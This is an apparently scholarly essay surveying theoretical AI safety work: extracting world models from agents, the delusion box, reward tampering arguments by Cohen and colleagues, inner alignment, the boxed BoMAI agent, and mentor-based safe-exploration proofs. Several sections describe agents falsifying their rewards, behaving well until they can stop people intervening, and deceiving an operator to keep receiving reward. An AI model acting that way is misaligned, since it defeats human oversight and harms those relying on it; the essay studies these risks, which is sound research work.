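A deployed agent often has to find out for itself which environment it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that sees only its own history. Two environments share a state in which they require different actions, and every near-optimal policy is likely to pass through it. If one agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory on reaching that state must depend on which environment it is in. The total variation distance between the two distributions of memory states, which is the largest difference in probability they give to any event, is at least

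1 − η₁ − η₂, with η = ε/(ρ·γᵗ·g) for each environment.

Here ε is the value the agent loses compared with the best policy, ρ is the minimum probability of reaching the state, t is the step at which the agent reaches it, and g is the value lost by taking a wrong action there. With ε = 0.05, ρ = 1, γ = 0.99, t = 10 and g = 0.5 in both environments, the distance is at least 0.78. Someone who could read the agent's memory could then tell two equally likely environments apart at least 89 per cent of the time.

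Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a small maze in which a corridor leads to a fork. In one of its two versions, the up and down actions are swapped. Agents without memory reached the right end 19 per cent of the time, and agents with memory 75 to 88 per cent. When the agents first reached the fork, their internal states gave no indication of which version they were in. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, a simple classifier could identify the version from its internal state with at least 97 per cent accuracy.

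The corridor is the same in both versions, so an agent's memory must also be the same when it first arrives. Strictly, this means no agent can be as close to optimal as the theorem requires. The agents still succeed because a wrong turn wastes only a few steps, unlike the fatal pull in world B.

### What an extracted model would tell an overseer

Richens and colleagues think their theorem could help with safety. Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the environment, for example to check a plan before the agent carries it out. People may not be able to build such a model for a domain in which a capable agent already succeeds, so Richens and colleagues suggest extracting it from the agent. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long-term goals, where problems such as reward hacking become more serious.

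But an observer may be able to recover information from a policy that the agent doesn't use as a model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. For example, with 20 states, 5 actions and 50 tries, the procedure involves about 100,000 either-or questions. A lookup table that stored the right answers, along with directions from every state to every other, would succeed as often as possible. An observer could extract accurate probabilities from the table, even though it never computes the consequences of an action.

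*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) further supports the objection. The paper extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided δ is below one half, since an agent that tossed a coin for every bet could have a failure rate of one half and reveal nothing. It also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the state, even if every state looks the same to them. This second extension relies on the goals referring to the hidden states. After its first action, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, so it only has to work out which of two events is more likely under random movement. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

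How much the objection matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. For facts about the environment, the lookup table's answers are as good as a planner's. But an overseer who wants to know whether the agent expects its next action to injure somebody needs the predictions the agent acts on, and the theorem's procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities instead. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure would recover the agent's own beliefs if the agent were competent as judged by its own model, but this assumes that the agent has a model.

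The overseer also has to name the states and outcomes in advance. An overseer who wants to know about injuries next door must think to set goals that mention the person next door. The number of questions grows with the square of the number of states, so the overseer cannot ask them all in any realistic environment. The procedure relies on the agent to pursue whatever goal the overseer sets. An agent with other aims might bet differently, and the probabilities computed from its bets would then be wrong.

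## Why a correct model does not settle what the agent pursues

Suppose the agent whose right lever injures somebody in the next room has an exact world model. If it maximizes reward alone, it pulls the right lever for a reward of 0.9. If it also subtracts 10 for each injury, it pulls the left lever for a reward of 0.5. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference in behaviour comes entirely from what the agent maximizes.

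AIXI maximizes the reward in its percepts. Its designers can try to make that reward high only when the agent does what they want, but a capable agent may find a way to raise the reward directly.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study AIXI-like agents that can alter their own inputs. An inner environment produces observations, which pass through a "delusion box" before reaching the agent. The box applies a function to each observation, and the agent chooses that function as part of its action. At first the function changes nothing. The box stands for any shortcut a real-world agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

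A reinforcement learning agent can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that its world contains a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and can't get less than 0 otherwise. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which allows for the maximum reward in any world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

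P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is 67 per cent if r̄ is 0.5 and 91 per cent if r̄ is 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to reach the threshold. AIXI might never explore that much, since its prior can make it avoid an action forever.

Other goals can lead to the same behaviour. A goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations match a target, so it can have the box produce the shortest matching sequence. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation, so it can use the box to make its observations easy to predict. Both agents stop observing the world, whereas the reinforcement learning agent can falsify its reward and still observe everything else. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it can't learn anything about the inner environment from invented observations.

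Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In their example, the only possible replacement is a program that sets the box to show 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment gets full reward for exactly as long as its original code survives, so it behaves like an agent whose sole goal is survival. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments". They expect that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.

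Some researchers suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent would resist delusion, but it would have no reason to avoid harming people, and it would learn most from actions whose effects it can't yet predict.

### Two explanations for the same rewards

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the problem begins when an agent has to learn its goal from rewards. People send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

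In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets aside the problem of measuring what people want by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera films the number, and a program reads it and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its rewards by the task hypothesis, that the reward equals the number on the box, or by the signal hypothesis, that it equals the number the camera picks up. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses assign the same probability to all the data, so their relative weight never changes.

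Suppose now that the agent could hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Ordinary work keeps the number on the box at 0.6, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth 60. Holding up the card interrupts the work, and under the task hypothesis it gives no reward for that step. But one step is enough to show which hypothesis is true. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent can keep the card up forever, which is worth 100. If not, it goes back to work, and the experiment leaves it with 59.4. When the agent gives the signal hypothesis a probability of p, the experiment is worthwhile if

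100p + 59.4(1 − p) > 60,

which means p above about 1.5 per cent. Ring and Orseau's threshold would be 71 per cent here. It is so much higher because it ignores the option of trying the shortcut once and going back to work.

In an ordinary reinforcement learning program, the signal hypothesis is true, because the program adds up the numbers it receives. A convergence theorem therefore can't ensure that the agent keeps to its task. The card is worth 100 and ordinary work 60. An agent with a less accurate model might keep working, but once the model's error about every policy's value falls below 20, the simulation lemma implies that the agent will not choose a lifetime of ordinary work.

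### Which premises are proved

Cohen and colleagues say that they "argue" for their conclusion "given a few assumptions". Only the ambiguity can be proved, provided both hypotheses start with some weight. The steps from there to tampering depend on judgements about the agent and the world.

The agent first has to think of the signal hypothesis. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* states the paper's assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent will generate hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does. It supports this assumption with the example that an agent could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good at guessing what causes a patient's depression.

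The agent must also weigh what it could gain from an experiment against what it could lose. AIXI does so by definition, but a trained network might not. The agent's prior must not be too biased against the signal hypothesis. In the card example, a prior below 1.5 per cent would prevent the test, and the definition of a universal prior does not determine whether an agent starts above or below that threshold. The agent must also expect to lose little by running the test, which it wouldn't if it expected people to destroy it as soon as they saw a card.

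Finally, the agent must be able to protect the signal. Suppose that after each step with the card up, people have a 1 per cent chance of noticing and switching the agent off for good. The card is then worth only about 50, so the agent does better to keep working. If it can first cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, the card is worth about 91. This agent has a reason to behave well until it can stop people from intervening. The argument assumes that a way to stop them exists and that the agent would succeed. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* summarizes the last assumption as the claim that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one at any winnable game.

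In his essay, Cohen assigns probabilities to these judgements. They don't come from any theorem, and he deliberately biases them towards optimism. He gives a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by people who take no care to avoid the argument will violate at least one of its six assumptions. Adding other routes to survival, such as enforced laws, raises the total chance of survival to 61 per cent, which leaves at least a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. By "dangerously advanced" he means able to take over the world, and he doesn't expect human-level AI to pose this risk.

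### Whether trained networks pursue reward

AIXI pursues reward because its definition requires it to, but engineers train a neural network without writing any such requirement into it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has objected that reward shapes trained systems without being what they aim at, as Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, reports. A simple training rule shows why this is plausible:

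θ ← θ + α·R·∇ log π(a | h).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, α for the size of the update and R for the reward that followed action a after history h. The rule makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that came after them. It doesn't require the network to receive R as an input or to represent reward at all. If the network never held up the card during training, no update made that action more likely, so the network might predict exactly what holding up the card would do and still go on working.

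Cohen replies that an agent can't do some tasks well without aiming at reward. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each one 50 times. To play well, it has to use the first rewards to work out what produces reward in that game, then act to get more. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to consider it elsewhere and find that it works there too. He also rejects an argument based on human psychology, that people learn from dopamine without trying to maximize it. He argues that this would be good evidence about reinforcement learners only if people were pure reinforcement learners, but people have many innate desires that no reward taught them.

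The video game example shows that a sufficiently versatile agent must be able to treat reward as evidence about what to do, but it is less convincing about what the agent would do in a job it already understands. Seeking reward "works" there in that it brings more reward, which would matter if the agent already wants reward or if training is still updating the agent. An agent with fixed weights and some other aim would have no reason to switch to seeking reward.

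One commenter on Wyeth's post objects that AIXI theory does not address inner alignment, because the theory takes the agent's utility function as given. Inner alignment is the question of whether a network's goal matches the signal that trained it. *Reward Function Design* describes one way a mismatch can arise. Many systems evaluate plans with a learned value function instead of the real reward. Training makes the two agree in familiar situations, but they may differ in the unfamiliar situations that an inventive plan leads to.

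Wyeth agrees that this is a major obstacle but thinks AIXI can represent something similar. AIXI has to learn how its environment produces rewards, and a bad prior can leave it permanently convinced of a wildly wrong explanation. It would still be maximizing expected reward, but an observer might think it had the wrong goal. Wyeth also expects trained systems to become more like AIXI. Developers want these systems to keep learning during long tasks, so the systems will receive many reward-based updates and may even see the rewards as text.

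Wyeth lists three ways in which such a system might still stop pursuing reward. Deployment may handle rewards differently from training. The system may reflect on itself and stop caring about rewards. Or it may have wanted a proxy all along that matched reward until something changed, such as the year. After discussions with Cohen, Wyeth takes the last two less seriously than he did, because training pushes the system towards reward across a very wide range of tasks and several changes of setting. He doesn't see why a new date would disrupt the system's goal without also disrupting its abilities.

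One possible answer is that an agent's predictions and goals get different feedback. Evidence contradicts a wrong prediction whether or not anyone is training the agent, but only a reward or some other correction can counter a wrong goal. Wyeth is not confident that he has resolved the matter, and he warns against proceeding as though there were no problem. In a comment on his post, someone who appears to be Cohen says that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, but doubts that highly advanced agents will suffer from it.

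A network's developers face the same kind of ambiguity as the agent with the camera. A network that pursues reward and one that aims to do the task behave identically wherever nobody can tamper with the reward, so the developers can't tell from good behaviour there which one they have. Wyeth considers both possibilities dangerous by default. But they require different precautions, because a plan for controlling a reward-seeker may fail on a network that pursues something else.

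### Giving AIXI a different goal

If the reward signal is the weak point, a designer could remove it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, keep AIXI's mixture and its planner but replace the total reward with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history of actions and percepts:

V(π, ξ) = E[u(a₁e₁a₂e₂…)].

The expectation is over the histories that policy π would produce in the mixture ξ. The percepts need not include any reward.

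Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if u is continuous, meaning that the first n steps determine its value more and more closely as n grows. Discounted reward has this property. If u is not continuous, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose the agent is rewarded only the first time it presses a button, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. The agent can always get slightly more by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

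The designer also has to decide what a history is worth if it ends early, because AIXI's hypothesis class contains programs that stop producing percepts. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the history first. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t). If the agent earns nothing after the history ends, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter also study a rule that treats the missing part of the history as unknown and assumes the lowest possible rewards. Here the lowest reward is 1, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3, and an agent with the same beliefs chooses action 2 instead of action 1.

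Wyeth and Hutter note that alignment may call for a utility function that users can specify. Their theorem allows one, but somebody still has to write it. A utility function of percepts could reward camera images in which nobody is hurt, and the agent could satisfy it by covering the camera. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had a utility function of percepts, and the agent used the delusion box.

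Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining utility on the state of the world in the agent's model instead. In the card example, the model would represent the box and the card separately, so the agent would expect to gain nothing by blocking the camera. Hibbard accepts that this requires an accurate model but argues that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting themselves.

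Convergence theorems are not enough for this proposal, though, because they guarantee only accurate predictions of percepts. A utility function written to read the number on the box from one program may fail on another that makes the same predictions, because the second program may not represent the number in a form the function can read. Wyeth warns researchers against plans that rely on looking into an alien model and finding human values clearly labelled.

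Regret bounds also become harder to interpret when the agent can't observe the reward it is supposed to maximize. According to *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a theorist can replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's beliefs without changing any policy's expected utility. But regret is then measured against the best policy for an agent that knows how the environment works and still has to guess at the reward. An agent could match that benchmark without ever learning what the reward was.

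### BoMAI: removing the reason to seek power

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that still pursues reward but is designed so that controlling the outside world would not help it get more. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes only the reward in the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. If the operator opens the door early, the episode ends and the remaining rewards are 0. By the time the agent's actions can affect anything outside the room, the rewards it maximizes are already fixed.

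The agent also has to believe this, and whether it does depends on which of the two reward hypotheses it uses. In one, the reward is what the operator gives, and in the other it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two fit the data equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent that used the second might trick the operator into starting something outside that later changed the stored number.

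Since the data don't distinguish between these models, Cohen and colleagues rely on the prior. Each model is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ memory cells during one, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events during the episode, which should take extra memory. With β = ½, a model that needs 100 more cells than another has a prior weight about 10^30 times smaller.

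The safety theorem has two formal assumptions. The first is realizability for the environment and for the policy of a human mentor who takes over in exploratory episodes. The second is that any sufficiently accurate model needs more memory than the true model if it lets the agent's effects on the outside world influence its current rewards. The room must also be perfectly sealed and the computer free from tampering. Under these conditions, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Another theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

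Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence of the second assumption in the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Among agents that scored above the median, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is only weak evidence about the particular pairs of models that matter here.

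The memory penalty also applies to the true model, which raises the usual limit on a Bayesian mixture's total error. If the true model needs a million cells, the limit rises by about a million bits when β = ½ and by about ten million when β = 1/1,024. The theorem doesn't bound how long the agent takes to become harmless, and Cohen and colleagues give only informal reasons to expect that it would be safe before then.

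In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of an earlier version, one commenter argued that an eventual guarantee doesn't need a special prior. The commenter reasoned that the tampering model loses weight each time the agent tries to benefit from altered memory and fails, so the agent can make only finitely many attempts. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof that didn't depend on the agent behaving dangerously in the meantime.

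Others questioned how useful or benign the agent would be even if the theorem held. Paul Christiano pointed out that it would give answers that look good to a human, which may differ from good answers. Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they require emergency treatment. If they did, BoMAI would have a reason to say no, because the operator would otherwise leave the room and end its rewards. Cohen conceded that the operator can reward only an answer that sounds plausible. He and his colleagues treat deception as a fault that people can correct by trial and error, since the agent has no use for power outside the room. That is reasonable for answers that people can check before acting on them, but the operator in Dai's example may not get a second try.

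## Proofs that add a safety premise: mentors and pessimism

In the two-lever example, an agent without help can't raise its chance of finding the better lever without raising its chance of ruin by the same amount. With a mentor who knows which world they are in and always chooses the better lever, the agent can find out safely by handing over a single pull, because the mentor never makes the fatal one. If the mentor pulls right, the agent sees a reward of 0.9 and learns that it is in world G, and if the mentor pulls left, it learns that it is in world B.

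The inference from the left pull relies on a premise about the mentor. If the mentor had never noticed the right lever, the agent could learn nothing from a left pull. The agent can't safely test this premise, so the designer has to supply it. The proofs that use mentors differ mainly in how much they assume about the mentor and in which disasters they cover.

### Kosoy's sane advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that faces traps and gets no resets. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor, whose action it then observes. The agent knows each state's reward but not how actions change the state. It considers N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. The proof assumes that one of these hypotheses is exactly right and that there are finitely many states and actions.

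Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if, in every state, it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and takes a long-run optimal action with probability above ε. A sane advisor can still take suboptimal actions most of the time. In world G, an advisor with ε = 0.1 might pull the right-hand lever only slightly more than one time in ten. If the agent delegates 100 times and the advisor pulls the left-hand lever every time, the odds of G against B fall by a factor of more than 37,000.

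The agent chooses its policies by Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers implies that the advisor would never take that action in that state. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so an action that passes the check is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still among those considered. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, which lets it take calculated risks but leaves a small chance that it drops the true one.

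The limit on the average loss per step shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the effective horizon grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the limit falls by a factor of 10 and the number of delegations rises by the same factor. The limit also grows like N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, it stays above the largest possible loss until the horizon exceeds about 10^18 steps, ignoring constant factors.

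Kosoy defines safety in terms of reward. Suppose the right lever always gives a reward of 0.9 but injures somebody in the next room. An advisor who refuses to pull it never takes the optimal action, so the advisor isn't sane by the definition and the theorem doesn't apply. An advisor who pulls it occasionally counts as sane, and the agent learns to pull it forever.

MIRI's *New paper* (2019), which announces Kosoy's result, acknowledges that the models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. It describes two extensions that Kosoy left out of the paper. In one, given certain assumptions, no one, including the advisor, ever corrupts the agent's reward or the advice it receives. In the other, the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not have mitigated alone.

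### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues drop the restriction to finite environments. Their agent, Mentee, has a prior over all environments with computable probabilities and another over the mentor's possible policies. Both priors have finite entropy, and they include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. Mentee decides when to defer to the mentor much as Inq decides when to explore, except that Mentee gets its information by watching the mentor. The probability that it defers therefore tends to zero, as Inq's probability of exploring does.

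Mentee's predictions converge for its own policy and for the mentor's. If the mentor's policy remained clearly better, Mentee's predictions would reflect this and it would change its behaviour, so its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof assumes a bounded planning horizon but doesn't require the mentor to perform well.

Only Mentee's exploration is safe. At every other step, it maximizes expected reward under its posterior, as AIXI does. Suppose Mentee starts in world B and gives G a probability of 0.56. Under the paper's formula, the probability that it defers at the first step is at most about 0.64, so it has at least a 35 per cent chance of pulling the fatal lever before the mentor has shown it anything. Cohen and colleagues accept that Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe overall, because poor generalization could lead it to destruction while it exploits what it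 has learned.

They also tested an approximation of Mentee on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps.

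### Planning for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is also cautious when it acts alone. The agent selects world models in descending order of posterior weight until together they hold more than a share β of the total. It then follows the policy with the best worst case over this set, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does over its set of distributions.

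Suppose β is 0.95 and the agent gives G a probability of 0.9. The top set then contains both worlds. In B the right lever is worth nothing, so the agent pulls left. An ordinary Bayesian planner would pull right once the probability of G passed 5/9, but this agent waits until it passes 0.95.

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, then calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero. For example, with values scaled between 0 and 1, an agent that draws G and a mentor who pulls right compares the mentor's value of 0.9 with its own worst-case value of 0.5. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers after one in five such draws.

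Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that the agent's value ends up at least as high as the mentor's. Any model that keeps a positive share of the posterior must eventually make the same predictions as the true environment about what actually happens, so the worst case ends up close to the truth. They assume that the agent's classes contain the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that the true rewards never fall below some positive level.

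Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. The designer first fixes a complexity class of events, which determines the class of world models. For any event E in that class, some value of β makes it as likely as the designer wishes that the agent will not cause E unless the mentor has already caused it. Nobody has to define E, which matters because designers can rarely list every way a system might fail.

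The mechanism relies on a copy of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and then gives no reward forever, the same kind of "hell" as in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. Before E happens, the data can't change the copy's weight relative to the true environment's. As long as the copy is in the top set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a different action or, if every action looks worthless, defers.

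A rough calculation shows how pessimistic the agent has to be. The copy can't drop out of the top set while its weight is above 1 − β. If the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe and E takes another 100, the copy starts with a weight of about 2^(−1100). For it to stay in the top set forever with 99 per cent probability, 1 − β must be around 10^(−333). Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that exact calculations would be intractable and hope that approximations will preserve the results. They also cite Chris Gaskett's 2003 finding, from experiments, that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

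### How often an agent must ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the Bayesian posterior, which is usually too hard to compute, with a measure of similarity. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these probabilities for the actions taken over all T steps, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities, because in real life people see only whether a disaster has occurred.

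An agent that rarely asks the mentor for help has to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalization, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor would do for a different input, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant λ times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1. So in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking the mentor on a fixed share of its steps or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

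The construction draws inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divides this interval into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk rising from zero at the section's edges to a peak in the middle. Which action is safe varies independently between sections, so asking about one section gives no information about the others. With λ = 1, the risky action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000.

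If the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the sections contain no question, and there the agent can only guess. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Each would have looked almost harmless, but together they reduce its chance of avoiding catastrophe to about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn online if there were no danger. A finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient for this. It is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that they are drawn from distributions that an opponent chooses but can't make too concentrated. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set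 of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible pattern of two actions.

Suppose a surgeon operates on every spot above a certain size. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no rule in it operates on the smaller of two spots and leaves the larger. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can keep presenting sizes between the largest spot the surgeon has left alone and the smallest one removed. With smooth inputs, the opponent can't choose sizes that precisely. The construction with 10,000 independent sections has a VC dimension of 10,000, and the proof makes this number grow with T, so no finite limit on the VC dimension holds for every T.

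Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that assigns a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class and lowers that weight when the mentor's answer contradicts the policy. The agent asks the mentor for help at random times. Otherwise, it draws a policy according to the weights to propose an action, but still asks for help if the new input is too far from every stored input for which the mentor took that action. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one.

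If n numbers describe each input, the upper bound on regret over T steps shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows at most like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. The total chance of catastrophe therefore approaches the mentor's as T grows. If we also ignore constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10.

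The guarantee depends on how good the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

### Irreversible environments

This model concerns only avoiding catastrophe, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions have permanent effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, no resets and moves that the agent can't undo.

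These proofs compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn by following its own path from the same starting state. An agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided therefore keeps losing reward relative to the mentor for the rest of the run. Such an agent would still meet the standard of asymptotic optimality.

As before, the new algorithm follows an ordinary online learner in familiar states and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. The agent never observes rewards or risks, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the risk function. That function can therefore be chosen afterwards, in the proof, to measure how far the agent's path departs from the mentor's. Suppose regret in the catastrophe model, now defined as the sum of the extra risks, is at most R. Then the agent loses at most (T + 1)·R in reward. Since R tends to zero as T grows, the average loss per step does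 too.

The limits on lost reward and on the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 if n is 1, 530,000 if n is 10 and 930,000 if n is 100. An agent in a world that takes 100 numbers to describe might therefore ask on nine steps out of ten. Plaut and colleagues explain that the questions have to cover an n-dimensional space, and suggest data collected in advance could greatly reduce how many are needed.

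The theorem now requires local generalization of the transition probabilities, and the agent must see the full state and measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this perfect distance measure to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Kosoy's agent can approach the optimal policy because a sane advisor sometimes demonstrates it, whereas this agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as its mentor.

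### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) return to AIXI's universal mixture and make the agent pessimistic by changing only the rewards it considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the mixture also contains environments that give a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new, which as far as it knows could bring a reward of −L.

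The agent normally follows the policy with the highest expected value in the mixture, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. If that highest value is −1 or less, the agent lets a mentor act for that step. It also hands over control at random to learn. At step t, unless a mentor is already in control, it starts a demonstration with probability t^(−1/3), and a randomly chosen mentor acts for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, demonstrations take up about 70 per cent of the agent's time after a million steps, but only about 4 per cent after 10^12.

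The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, excluding mentors it almost never picks. Over T steps, the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls in value grows no faster than about T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. The agent therefore matches or beats that mentor on all but a share of steps that shrinks toward zero as T grows.

The safety theorem covers any event E that a program can recognize from the history and the latest action. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest such program. There is a constant C such that if

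L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent's own policy never causes E until a mentor has caused it.

To see why, consider the programs in the mixture that behave like the agent's world until E happens and then give −L forever. Just after E happens for the first time, these programs hold a share s of the posterior, and s is at least 2^(−K(E)) times a constant. The agent can't expect more than 1 from the rest of the mixture, so its value is at most

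(1 − s)·1 + s·(−L) = 1 − s(L + 1).

If L + 1 is at least 2/s, this value is −1 or less. The agent's own policy acts only when its best action has a value above −1, so it can't choose an action that completes E.

Unlike the required β for Cohen and Hutter's agent, the required L doesn't depend on the complexity of the true environment. But the protection weakens each time E recurs. If L is 1,024 times the minimum, mentors have to cause the first 37 occurrences of E, and after that the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it.

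This theorem can rule out harm that doesn't reduce the reward. Suppose pulling the right lever injures somebody in the next room. The event "somebody pulls the right lever" has a very short description, so with a large enough L, the agent won't pull that lever until a mentor has. But the agent behaves the same way in world G, where the lever is harmless and gives more reward.

### What a large L costs

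Ebtekar and Cohen also limit how often the value falls low enough to trigger a handover. If w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment, the expected number of such steps is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)).

A value of −1 or less requires the discount-weighted average probability of a negative reward over the coming steps to be at least 1/L. No negative reward ever arrives, so each such prediction adds to the mixture's total error, which is bounded. A larger L lowers the probability that triggers a handover, so the same total error allows more handovers. Discounting helps because the agent only has to become confident about the near future, whereas convergence over all time can be extremely slow.

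Suppose a designer wants to exclude an event that takes 100 bits to describe. L must then be at least 2^(100+C), which is about 1.3 × 10^30 even if C is zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment of 1,000 bits, the limit on safety handovers is

1.3 × 10^30 × 100 × 693 ≈ 9 × 10^34.

An agent making a billion decisions a second since the Big Bang would have made only about 4 × 10^26. Lowering the limit to a million handovers would require an L of about 14. The safety theorem would then cover only events with descriptions shorter than four bits, even with C at zero. The larger L also weakens the capability theorem, whose limit includes the term 6(L + 1)²·T^(2/3). With that L, the term exceeds the greatest possible total shortfall until T reaches about 10^183.

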